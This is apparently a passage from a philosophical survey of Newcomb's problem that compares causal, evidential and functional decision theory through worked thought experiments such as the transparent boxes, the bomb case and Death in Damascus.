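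Suppose she may also decline to bet. She then learns from Satan only what to expect if she bets. Price argues that Lewis's decision theory, which uses unconditional credences, must return to a credence of 0.5 in heads and recommend betting on heads. Yet it would be strange if being allowed to decline a free bet changed which bet was better.

A short calculation, which is not Price's, suggests that Lewis has an answer. If β is her credence that she will bet, her unconditional credence in heads is

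0.01β + 0.5(1 − β)

Betting on heads is better only if this is above one third, which requires β to be below about 0.34. But she knows the bet is free, so she should be nearly certain that she will take it. CDT then recommends betting on tails, whether or not she can refuse the bet.

Another of Price's examples is harder for Lewis. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads, and the agent may also take a visible $1,000. Satan tells her that, in future cases, the coin lands tails 99% of the time when people take only the opaque box and heads 99% of the time when they also take the $1,000.

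Lewis's dependency hypotheses specify chances, and the only one the agent believes here is that the coin is fair whatever she does. To value each option under that hypothesis, she needs a probability for tails. If she uses the chance, she ignores the crystal ball. If she uses Satan's information, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so by Lewis's own formula she should one-box. Lewis set aside cases of foreknowledge, calling them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Price replies that Newcomb's problem is strange too, and that if we set a theory aside in one kind of strange case, we may not be able to trust it in another.

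Price's solution adapts a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall. Hall treats chance as an expert on what the evidence supports. If a crystal ball makes tails almost certain, then the chance of tails, given that evidence, is high, and the Principal Principle needs no exception. Similarly, Price proposes that B depends causally on A just in case an expert agent would take

P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

when working out the evidential value of bringing about A. In Newcomb's problem, the million is more probable given one-boxing, so it depends causally on the choice.

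### News from time travellers

Nikk Effingham's case for causal one-boxing is limited to time travel. Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote his example of a man whose future self arrives dying of radiation sickness and says a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past, so the man must eventually travel back and deliver this message, but the message need not be true. If the agent tricks him into believing there has been a war, poisons him with polonium and sends him back, she can account for everything she has seen without a war. Effingham thinks she should do it.

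This looks like what Lewis called managing the news, or acting to get good evidence about something one can't influence, but Effingham denies that it is. He starts with a healthy man who plans to travel to 1930 and kill his own grandfather, and a bookmaker who offers odds of ten million to one on his success. Nobody should take the bet, because success is impossible. The man may have a steady hand and a reliable gun, but if he tried, he would fail, perhaps because the gun jammed. Effingham concludes that when we ask what would happen, a possible course of events, however unlikely, always counts as closer to reality than an impossible one.

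He then describes an enemy whom the agent can trick into trying to use a time machine. Only a very improbable virus could kill the enemy before the journey. The agent would lose 20 units of value by playing the trick, gain 1,000 if the enemy died, and lose 10,000 if the journey succeeded. Effingham holds that most journeys into the past are impossible and that the rest would require remarkable coincidences. So if she tricked the enemy, the virus would strike, and if she didn't, it almost certainly wouldn't. The trick is worth about 980 and doing nothing is worth about 0. No physical process connects the trick to the virus, but Effingham thinks that this kind of dependence either is causal or should replace causal dependence in such cases. If he is right, the agent can play the trick for a causal theorist's reasons.

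Bourne and Caddick Bourne object that the argument doesn't extend to his other examples. In one, an agent at an archaeological dig sees tomorrow's newspaper, which reports that a person with one thumb will find a statue. She wants the statue more than her thumb, everyone else seems to have both thumbs, and she has hedge clippers. If the report is true, she can't find the statue while she has both thumbs. But it doesn't follow that she would find it if she cut one off, because somebody else might lose a thumb and find it instead.

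She could rule this out by holding fixed that everyone else keeps both thumbs. But together with the report, that implies she will find the statue. She might then be pleased about the statue, regret that she is going to lose a thumb somehow, and start digging. The objection seems right. Effingham's rule about impossible events shows that having two thumbs would prevent her from finding the statue, but not that cutting one off would lead her to it.

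Bourne and Caddick Bourne are less convincing about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction mechanism receives a true record from the future of how many boxes the agent takes. The agent is certain that the million is there if and only if she takes one box. They still think a causal theorist can reasonably try to take both. If the million isn't there, she at least gets $1,000. If it is, some accident will stop her from taking the second box, but she will have tried. They accept that she could also reasonably choose one box.

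Under Lewis's formula, she doesn't seem to have this freedom. Suppose that in one of every hundred attempts to take both boxes, she accidentally takes only the opaque one. Trying to take both is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. Trying to take both looks reasonable only if she treats the opaque box's contents as settled independently of her choice, and she is certain that they aren't.

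Bourne and Caddick Bourne also defend two-boxing more generally, by distinguishing being irrational from looking absurd. A man who rejects superstition walks under a ladder, trips and loses his keys down a drain. He looks ridiculous to his superstitious friend, but he has made no mistake. Similarly, each side's taunt in Newcomb's problem can make the other look absurd without giving it a reason to change its standards.

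Price's one-boxer can deny that she would have been richer if she had taken both boxes, because on her understanding of causation the opaque box would then have been empty. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that the two-boxer doesn't need her to agree. They are even prepared to defend a causal theorist who ignores Satan's information about the future and bets on heads, a position Price calls "mad-dog objectivism". They admit that this position may be embarrassing, but expect that to be rare because people seldom receive such information.

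### Using foreknowledge as a causal theorist

A causal theorist doesn't have to go this far, because she can use information from the future and still take both boxes. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, and imagines an oracle who supplies it. He argues that such knowledge creates no new problem for CDT.

One of Gallow's cases is a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. The oracle says the coin will land tails. If the agent used the coin's chances when supposing that she bets, the bet would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and CDT would recommend a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow attributes this bad recommendation to the way of supposing, not to CDT. Betting doesn't influence the coin, so she should hold its result fixed when she supposes that she bets. The bet is then worth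 −$50, and she should refuse it.

The same rule applies to Price's examples. An agent who trusts Satan bets on tails, because she is confident of tails and her bet doesn't influence the coin. But she also takes both boxes, since the coin would land the same way however many she took. The conflict that Price found in Lewis's views therefore depends on describing the possibilities in terms of chances, as Lewis does, and Gallow's version of CDT avoids it.

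In another case, Santa has put a toy in one of two gifts and coal in the other. One gift is for the agent and the other is for her sister. The agent must put a sticker on one of them, and the oracle says the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. Putting it on her own gift would be very good news. In an unpublished paper, Roberts argues it would also be a sensible way to get the toy, and so would cause Santa's earlier choice. Gallow assumes it would not, and concludes that she has no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other.

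To make this plausible, he asks us to imagine that the sister is choosing and must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. Someone who could see inside the gifts would think she was wasting her money. If she has the toy, she would have it anyway, and if she has the coal, a sticker won't help.

Foreknowledge can also create the illusion that a choice makes no difference. A pauper is about to go into battle, with a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. The oracle tells him that he will survive, so he may think that the armour would be a waste. Gallow sets the value of his life at 10 and the value of his savings at 1. If c is the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour, then:

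- Buying the armour: 9 + c
- Not buying it: 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above 0.2 and worse if c is below it. CDT's advice depends on what he expects to do, which Gallow considers a fault in the theory. But the fault is not new, since CDT's advice also varies in this way with an ordinary predictor, when nobody has foreknowledge.

Gallow nevertheless defends the comparison behind the advice. If the pauper buys the armour, it probably saves his life, but if he doesn't, he survives without it and keeps his savings. He is certain to survive either way, but it doesn't follow that he would have survived whatever he did. In a 1982 letter about a similar case, Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether it was rational to buy the armour.

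Sometimes the agent shouldn't assume the oracle is right. If the oracle says she will take $1 when she could have $100, Gallow thinks she should still take the $100. She would then have good reason to think that the oracle was wrong or that she had misremembered.

These cases answer the charge that CDT gives uniquely bad advice to people with foreknowledge, but not Price and Liu's argument. Gallow has to assume which events the choice influences, and a subjectivist would reject his assumption about Santa.

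### Can objective causation explain why it matters?

An objectivist can begin by pointing out that the correlation in Newcomb's problem has an ordinary explanation, the agent's state when the Predictor examined her. Dummett stipulated that nobody could find such an explanation for the missing bills in his example. Cavalcanti, who addresses his argument to readers not persuaded by Price, also thinks it important that an agent's causal story explain the correlations she observes.

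This suggests a criterion that doesn't mention dates. A correlation that is too reliable to be an accident shows causal influence if no common cause explains it. A causal theorist who accepts this can pay tuppence to say "Click!" and still take both boxes. The criterion is also clearly relevant to action, because in the smoking case the common cause is why giving up doesn't help. Kment's rule, which holds fixed whatever the decision doesn't causally affect, could use the same criterion.

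Price and Liu reply to any such proposal by imagining a correlation that fails the criterion but still seems useful. Newcomb's problem is already an example. If smoking and cancer merely share a cause, the correlation between them disappears among people who quit to avoid cancer, but people who take one box to get the million keep getting it. An objectivist has to explain why one-boxers are wrong to act on a correlation that continues to hold when they do.

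Gallow uses an informed observer to explain why leaving the $1,000 is a mistake. The agent wants money, not evidence that she has money, and someone who could see into the opaque box would see that leaving the $1,000 gained her nothing. A subjectivist will object that if she had taken both boxes, the observer would have seen the opaque box empty. So the explanation works only for someone who already holds the box's contents fixed.

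Even so, "mysterious" is too strong. People usually act to make a difference to what happens, and that is an intelligible reason for a decision theory to consider only the differences they can make. This reason may not persuade a one-boxer, but the one-boxer's appeal to long-run winnings doesn't persuade a two-boxer either.

### What agreement by redefinition would settle

Price expects some readers to object that his proposal is a verbal trick, because changing the meaning of "cause" can't make an irrational choice rational. He answers by comparing causation to chance. Hall and Lewis agree about how to bet after looking into a crystal ball and disagree only about whether the chances have changed. Similarly, one can say that CDT recommends one-boxing because the choice causes the prediction, or that Newcomb's problem is an exception to CDT. Price thinks one-boxing is rational in either case.

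The comparison helps Price less than he suggests. Hall and Lewis can treat their disagreement as terminological because they already agree about the bet, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which choice is rational. A two-boxer could accept Price's use of "cause" and restate her theory using "influence" for the relation she cares about. She would still take both boxes, and she would now disagree with both EDT and what Price calls CDT.

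Gallow makes a related point against Meek and Glymour, who argued that evidential and causal theorists share the same principles of choice and differ only about the causal processes involved in choosing. But the two kinds of theorist can disagree about what to do even when they agree about causes. In the sticker case, both could accept that the agent's choice is free of outside causes and that the sticker has no effect on Santa. The evidential theorist would still want the sticker on her own gift, while the causal theorist wouldn't care.

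Price's proposal does affect whether CDT itself requires the prediction to be independent of the choice. An agent who accepts his account can use Lewis's formula unchanged, with unconditional credences, and take one box. In the threshold calculation, her credence b in a causal link is 1. A two-boxer who has the same evidence about the Predictor but uses "cause" in the older sense sets b at 0. If the Predictor's accuracy is 0.99, the expected value of one-boxing under the formula is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing for the first agent and $1,000 lower for the second.

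## Calculating with subjunctive dependence

Price's one-boxer calls her choice a cause of the prediction. Another one-boxer could agree with the two-boxer that her choice has no causal influence on the prediction, but deny that the prediction would have been the same whatever she chose. Functional decision theory (FDT) takes this position. It holds that an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that FDT leads her to take one box without believing in backward causation.

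### Two calculators and one sum

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be almost certain that the other shows it too. Neither answer causes the other, since no signal passes between the machines and smashing the first would not change what the second shows. The answers match because both calculators compute the same function, which has only one value for those inputs.

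Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it subjunctively, so if the function had a different output, both would behave differently. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would write something else if the calculator displayed something else. Correlation alone isn't enough. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

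Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can agree without an ordinary common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but people might find one on the far side of the universe whose makers had discovered arithmetic independently. It would still show 7336, for mathematical rather than historical reasons.

Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a predictor to be a copy of what it predicts. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post defending the theory, describes a person who predicts that a calculator will display 76 for 34 + 42. Both the prediction and the display depend on addition. Similarly, a Predictor that accurately works through the agent's reasoning computes the same function she does when she chooses. If its model of her is imperfect, or her choice is partly random, the dependence is weaker but doesn't disappear.

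### Intervening on the function

To get the FDT graph, one takes the causal theorist's graph of Newcomb's problem and replaces the agent's inclination with F, the output of her decision function:

- F → act → payoff
- F → prediction → opaque box → payoff

An agent who follows FDT intervenes on F. Both arrows lead out of it, so the act and the prediction both respond. The formulas differ only in what they set:

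- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(O | do(act = A)) × V(O)
- FDT: U(A) = Σ P(O | do(F = A)) × V(O)

Setting the act changes a single event, her taking one box or two on this occasion, whereas setting F changes the function's output wherever anything computes it. Everything that doesn't depend on F stays fixed, just as CDT holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause.

If the accuracy is 0.99 and p is the causal theorist's credence that the box is full, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

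| | Chance of a full box if she one-boxes | Chance if she two-boxes | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | p | p | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who follows FDT will be nearly sure that she will take one box, and so 99% sure that the million is there. This doesn't give her a reason to take both boxes, because to evaluate that option she has to suppose that F is two-boxing, and on that supposition the million probably isn't there.

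The FDT figures are the same as the evidential theorist's. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) separates the two theories with a blackmail letter. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter, or if there are termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives and explains all this.

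For the evidential theorist, paying would mean that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing would mean that she has them and loses $1,000,000. She pays. In the FDT graph, an arrow runs from F to the sending of the letter but not to the termites. If t is the probability of termites, the expected losses are:

- Paying: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refusing: t × $1,000,000

Refusing is better, because paying affects only when the letter comes. CDT also recommends refusing, for the simpler reason that paying does nothing about termites.

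### A dilemma against an exact copy

The effect of the relation is easiest to see when there is no Predictor at all. Two players who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and the payoffs (the agent's first) are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

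Under CDT, the agent's credence that her copy cooperates is the same for both options. Whatever that credence is, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, just as taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Both players therefore defect, and each gets $1,000. Under FDT, the agent considers what would happen for each possible output of the function she shares with her copy. If it output cooperation, both would cooperate and she would get $1,000,000. If it output defection, both would defect and she would get $1,000. So she cooperates.

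Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. The players in Fourny's game theory cooperate too, but they must simply believe that they predict each other perfectly. Here the agent has evidence for the link, because she knows the other player reasons as she does.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz thinks that confessing is the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but that he would give agents different preferences if he wanted them to be successful. In his version, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares only about her own sentence should confess. If she cares equally about both sentences, the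 total is two years when both are silent and ten in every other case, so silence is never worse and sometimes better. Defenders of functional decision theory object that this replaces the problem with an easier one. Schwarz could accept that, because he is proposing a way to build agents, not a solution to the original dilemma.

A case raised in the comments under Schwarz's post gave him more trouble. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote, and all three reason from the same data. If they disagree, a cosmic ray has probably affected one of them, and landing at the nearest airport is best. A pilot's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree, and in that case landing is best. By causal reasoning, each pilot should therefore vote to land, and they would abandon every flight. Schwarz thought that, intuitively, they should vote to carry on, and he found CDT's apparent advice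 perplexing "at first glance". FDT gives the intuitive answer if the pilots' votes all depend on the same function.

### A best act that is causally dominated

Soares and Levinstein looked for a case in which every standard version of CDT would do badly. Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be and will go there whatever happens, and his predictions are never wrong. She can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to speak with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to her.

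| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent on Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus in every column. Since her choice has no causal influence on where Death waits, CDT rules out the climb whatever her credences are. She goes to one of the cities, dies there and gets nothing. Under FDT, Death's location varies with the output of the function, so she compares $0 for each city with $500 for Olympus, and climbs. An evidential theorist would climb too. Soares and Levinstein know of only one causal theory that might recommend climbing, Wolfgang Spohn's, which they call "very non-standard" and which also recommends one-boxing.

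They take a related case from Ahmed, without Olympus. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin to choose between the two cities, and Death cannot predict how it will land. The coin gives her an even chance of surviving, and without it she is certain to die. But in versions of CDT that Joyce and Frank Arntzenius defend, buying the coin is worth $499, while the better of the two cities always looks worth at least $500. The causal theorist refuses the coin because she treats Death's location as fixed when she considers each city.

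Causal theorists can answer as Lewis did about the missing million. An agent who dies on Olympus would have had $1,000 in either city, because Death was on the mountain. Schwarz writes that he knows of no case, including Ahmed's coin, in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. Neither side can use dominance to settle this. Olympus is worse in every column only if one holds Death's location fixed when comparing the rows, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance.

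### Bringing the relation into CDT

One could try to keep the causal formula and change only the conditionals in it. Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT in Gibbard and Harper's form, so that the theories differ only in the interpretation of "if A were done, O would result". Soares and Levinstein adapt dependency hypotheses in the same way, so that each hypothesis specifies what would be true if the agent's function had each possible output. In the four-row table for Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that the Predictor correctly computes her function puts all her credence on "full only if I one-box". The rest of Lewis's calculation is unchanged.

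Schwarz points out that, if this is the proposal, FDT is a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce understood it. He then argues that the proposal can't be stated this way. If an ordinary box is empty, we would naturally say that the agent would get nothing by taking only that box. A backtracking reading on which she would get a million is sometimes available, but it is less natural when the Predictor is less reliable.

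His other reason is stronger. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people who he predicts will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because an agent whose function outputs refusal probably never receives a threat. But then she has nothing to refuse. FDT is judging the act of refusing by a scenario in which she doesn't perform it. No ordinary conditional about the act can do that, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. The supposition has to be about the function:

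U(A) = Σ P(F = A □→ O) × V(O)

This keeps the form of Gibbard and Harper's formula but no longer starts from a person asking what would happen if she performed each act. It also drops the causal reading. Lewis's hypotheses are about causal dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares insist that their agent does not believe her choice sends any signal to the prediction. By Lewis's definition, she should therefore put all her credence on "full whatever I do" and "empty whatever I do", and CDT still advises her to take both boxes. Somebody could widen "influence" to include logical dependence, much as Price widened "cause", but a two-boxer could again restate her theory in the narrower sense.

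A second approach keeps every arrow causal and moves the intervention back to the common cause. In the earlier model, t was the agent's inclination when the Predictor examined her, a her act and s the prediction. Setting the inclination gives

P(a, s | do(t)) = P(a | t) × P(s | t)

If everyone acts on their inclination and the accuracy is 0.9, a one-boxing inclination is worth $900,000 and a two-boxing inclination $101,000. This calculation doesn't require supposing a mathematical falsehood. It also fits what causal theorists already accept, that an agent would do well to become a one-boxer before the examination. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, another forum post, describes such choices as "cooperating with your past self".

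But by the time she chooses, she cannot set her earlier inclination. The method also gives bad advice in the smoking case, where a lesion causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. The causal graph is the same as for Newcomb's problem, with the nodes renamed. If the agent could set the common cause, she would choose to have no lesion and no desire to smoke, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that she should give up cigarettes.

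Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two problems by asking what a causal theorist would bind herself to do in advance. Before the Predictor makes its prediction, she would gladly bind herself to take one box. But even before the cancer develops, she wouldn't bind herself to stop smoking, because that wouldn't protect her. So anyone who intervenes on the common cause must explain why the inclination is a suitable place to intervene and the lesion isn't. The obvious explanation is that the Predictor follows her reasoning and the lesion doesn't, which brings back the idea of a shared function. There is also no common cause to intervene on if two agents came to reason alike without any common history, like the makers of the distant calculator.

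### Seeing the bomb

FDT's advice is hardest to accept when the agent can see what the Predictor did. In a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the Predictor puts in the million if it expects her to leave the thousand on seeing a full box. CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, since she can see $1,001,000. FDT recommends leaving the thousand. Assume an accuracy of 0.99 and that she takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. The possible outputs for "I see a full box" are then worth:

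- Leaving the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case where this kind of advice looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she had predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note explaining this. If she had predicted Left, there would be no bomb. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect.

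Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000. If her function outputs Left, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and left out the bomb, so the expected loss is $1,000,000 / 10²⁴, far less than a cent. If it outputs Right, she loses $100. FDT therefore recommends Left unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* reports MacAskill's objection that this violates "guaranteed payoffs", the principle that an agent who knows each option's outcome for certain should take the best one.

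Defenders reply that people disposed to take Left nearly always find no bomb and save $100. They compare the case to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he is going to pay her $1,000 when they reach the city. Once he is there, paying gains him nothing, but hitchhikers who wouldn't pay usually die in the desert. A causal theorist can agree that these replies show why someone might want the disposition, but they don't show why an agent who is looking at the bomb should care about the many cases without one. People who think she should care are judging the whole policy, while MacAskill is judging the act.

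In a milder case from Schwarz, an agent can pay a blackmailer $1 once or be ruined. One commenter replied that FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and mistakenly threatens people who wouldn't with probability e. Paying loses $1 and refusing loses e × $1,000,000 on average, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below one in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could be that reliable, in which case his objection stands. He also admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

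In his most elaborate example, an agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows that they would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. For illustration, suppose that a life without children is worth $1,000,000, a life with them is worth $100,000, and her father's choice matched hers with probability 0.99. FDT then values having children at $99,000 (0.99 × $100,000) and not having them at $10,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000), even though she already exists.

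Some defenders of FDT call the story inconsistent because the agent's father had the same reason to have children only if his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replies that the agent only needs some reason to believe that her father made the same choice. Other defenders say the comparison is unfair because a CDT agent has no such link to a father who followed FDT, and so faces better odds.

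Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on fairness when they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals. They restrict the claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome depends on a box whose contents the agent can't influence. If subjunctive dependence counts, the problem is fair, but then the test for comparing the theories assumes the relation in dispute.

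### Supposing that a function had another output

If the agent's function outputs one-boxing for her situation, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in all of them. So to evaluate two-boxing, she must suppose a mathematical falsehood. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and they have no agreed theory of how to evaluate one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

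They wanted an operator that updates an agent's credences on a mathematical statement, whether or not the statement is true. With it, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if only finitely many pairs of primes differed by two. They did not know how to define such an operator, so their formula takes the graph as given. Pearl had shown how to construct causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for this kind of graph. Soares and Levinstein likewise wrote in 2017 that there was "as yet no full theory" of conditionals about logical impossibilities.

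Schwarz doubts that a theory will come easily. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that method, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, and it would also have contained a million and a round square. He also doubts that the agent's credences would still be probabilities, because she would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to use, requires coherent credences. It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes a different output for Newcomb's problem may hold fixed the function's outputs for other problems.

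Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. The comparison with conjectures is only partly helpful. A mathematician who considers whether a conjecture is false doesn't know that it is true, while an agent who understands FDT is almost certain that it recommends one-boxing and has to suppose that it doesn't.

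She might avoid the impossibility by supposing that she used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected this because the Predictor modelled her actual function. She would also have to imagine that the Predictor's model of it behaved like the new one, and the original problem would return. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this situation. Such agents exist, so this is an ordinary possibility, and he can't see why FDT needs anything stranger. She would still have to work out what the Predictor would have done with such an agent.

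Yudkowsky and Soares claim that causal theorists have the same difficulty. They argue that imagining a two-boxer taking one box while her function still outputs two-boxing is like imagining a working calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this, because they consider a scenario in which her function outputs one-boxing. Causal theorists could also answer with Lewis's account, on which a small miracle in the agent's brain would make her take one box without making any mathematical truth false, just as a cosmic ray could make a calculator show the wrong total. Her brain would then have failed to compute the function. A functional theorist could object that a malfunction isn't a decision, but a malfunction is at least possible.

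### When two processes run the same function

MacAskill also questions whether there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. His example is a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it reverses the signs of its answers, so for 2 + 2 it displays −4 instead of 4. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign minus sign means what ours does, but the same function if that country just uses the sign to mark positive numbers. Nothing inside the machines determines which interpretation is right, yet FDT's advice could depend on it.

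Defenders answer that the foreign machine must work out the ordinary sum before reversing the sign, so both machines depend on addition even if their final outputs differ. This makes the relation less sensitive to notation but also broader. One reader objected that we could equally say our calculator works out the foreign answer and then removes the sign. Most pairs of complicated processes probably share some step, so defenders have to explain which shared steps matter. Soares and Levinstein accept that FDT needs a notion of similarity between functions, because a Predictor may run only a decent approximation of the agent.

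In another of MacAskill's examples, a trait both inclines people towards one-boxing and determines, by some blind physical process, whether their opaque box is full. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill then supposes that someone observes the trait, predicts the choice from it and fills the box accordingly. FDT would seem to switch to one-boxing because a person has joined the causal chain, which MacAskill finds arbitrary. Defenders reply that FDT still recommends two-boxing, because the observer reads a trait and doesn't compute the agent's function. But one can imagine the observer gradually taking more of the agent's reasoning into account, and FDT needs some way to judge the cases in between.

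A short calculation, which is not from these authors, shows how much an agent has to decide about such cases. Let s be her credence that the prediction exactly follows the output of her function. If it doesn't, let the box be full with a probability g that is the same whatever she chooses. Under FDT, the options are worth:

- One-boxing: s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × g × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − s) × g × $1,000,000 + $1,000

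One-boxing is better when s is above 0.001, the same threshold as for a credence in backward causation. FDT can therefore advise an agent to take one box even if she is very unsure whether the Predictor runs her function. But if she is certain that it based its prediction only on her place of birth, s is zero, and FDT advises her to take both boxes however accurate the Predictor has been.

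## Calculating when the choice may come before the prediction

An agent who follows functional decision theory takes one box without thinking that her choice causes the prediction. According to two other arguments for one-boxing, the choice can cause the prediction because it may come before it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that a rational agent has in effect decided before the Predictor examines her. According to the simulation argument, the agent now deliberating may be a copy that the Predictor is running to make its prediction.

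### Deciding before the examination

Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that a causal theorist can take one box. He had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976 and used to accept Lewis's answer to "why ain'cha rich?", that two-boxers can't help it if the game rewards irrationality. He came to find this answer "self-pitying".

He separates the act of taking a box from the decision to take it. The act happens in front of the boxes. The decision is a state of mind, made up of beliefs, desires and an intention, and it can come much earlier, as when someone goes to bed with a plan and simply carries it out the next morning. If the agent decided before the examination, the causal graph is:

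- decision → act → money
- decision → prediction → money

All these arrows run forwards in time. The graph has the same shape as the functional theorist's, and deciding to take one box has a much higher expected utility, as it did when the agent set her earlier inclination. But Spohn's common cause is a mental event that happens at a particular time, so the agent doesn't have to suppose that a mathematical function had a different output.

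Ellery Eells had already drawn a similar graph, in which an unknown earlier cause influences both the prediction and the decision. Eells argued that an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about that cause from her act, and so should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause. He still thinks someone should smoke if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused cancer by a separate route.

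Spohn thinks his case is even stronger in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether she has the intention. By noon she has no reason to drink, since the scan is already over, so if she expects to decide then, she can't form the intention the night before. Spohn advises her to decide before midnight to drink, refuse to reconsider, and then drink.

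Ordinary decision graphs show only acts and events, so to turn his graph back into an ordinary decision problem, Spohn must remove the decision and record its effects in some other way. The usual rule for removing a common cause adds an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one, which here would run from the prediction to the act. But a causal theorist deletes every arrow into the act she is choosing, so this arrow would disappear and the theory would again recommend two-boxing. Spohn therefore has to make an exception to the rule.

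Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act back to the prediction. He says the arrow is only a trace of the common cause and doesn't represent backward causation. He defends the exception by arguing that the causal structure is the same whether a decision's other effects come before or after the act. A two-boxer can reply that the advice to take one box comes from the exception.

The argument has another difficulty, which Spohn admits may be its weak part. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but someone may first hear of Newcomb's problem when she is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she was "committed to one-box all along" and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she may have held for years without thinking about it.

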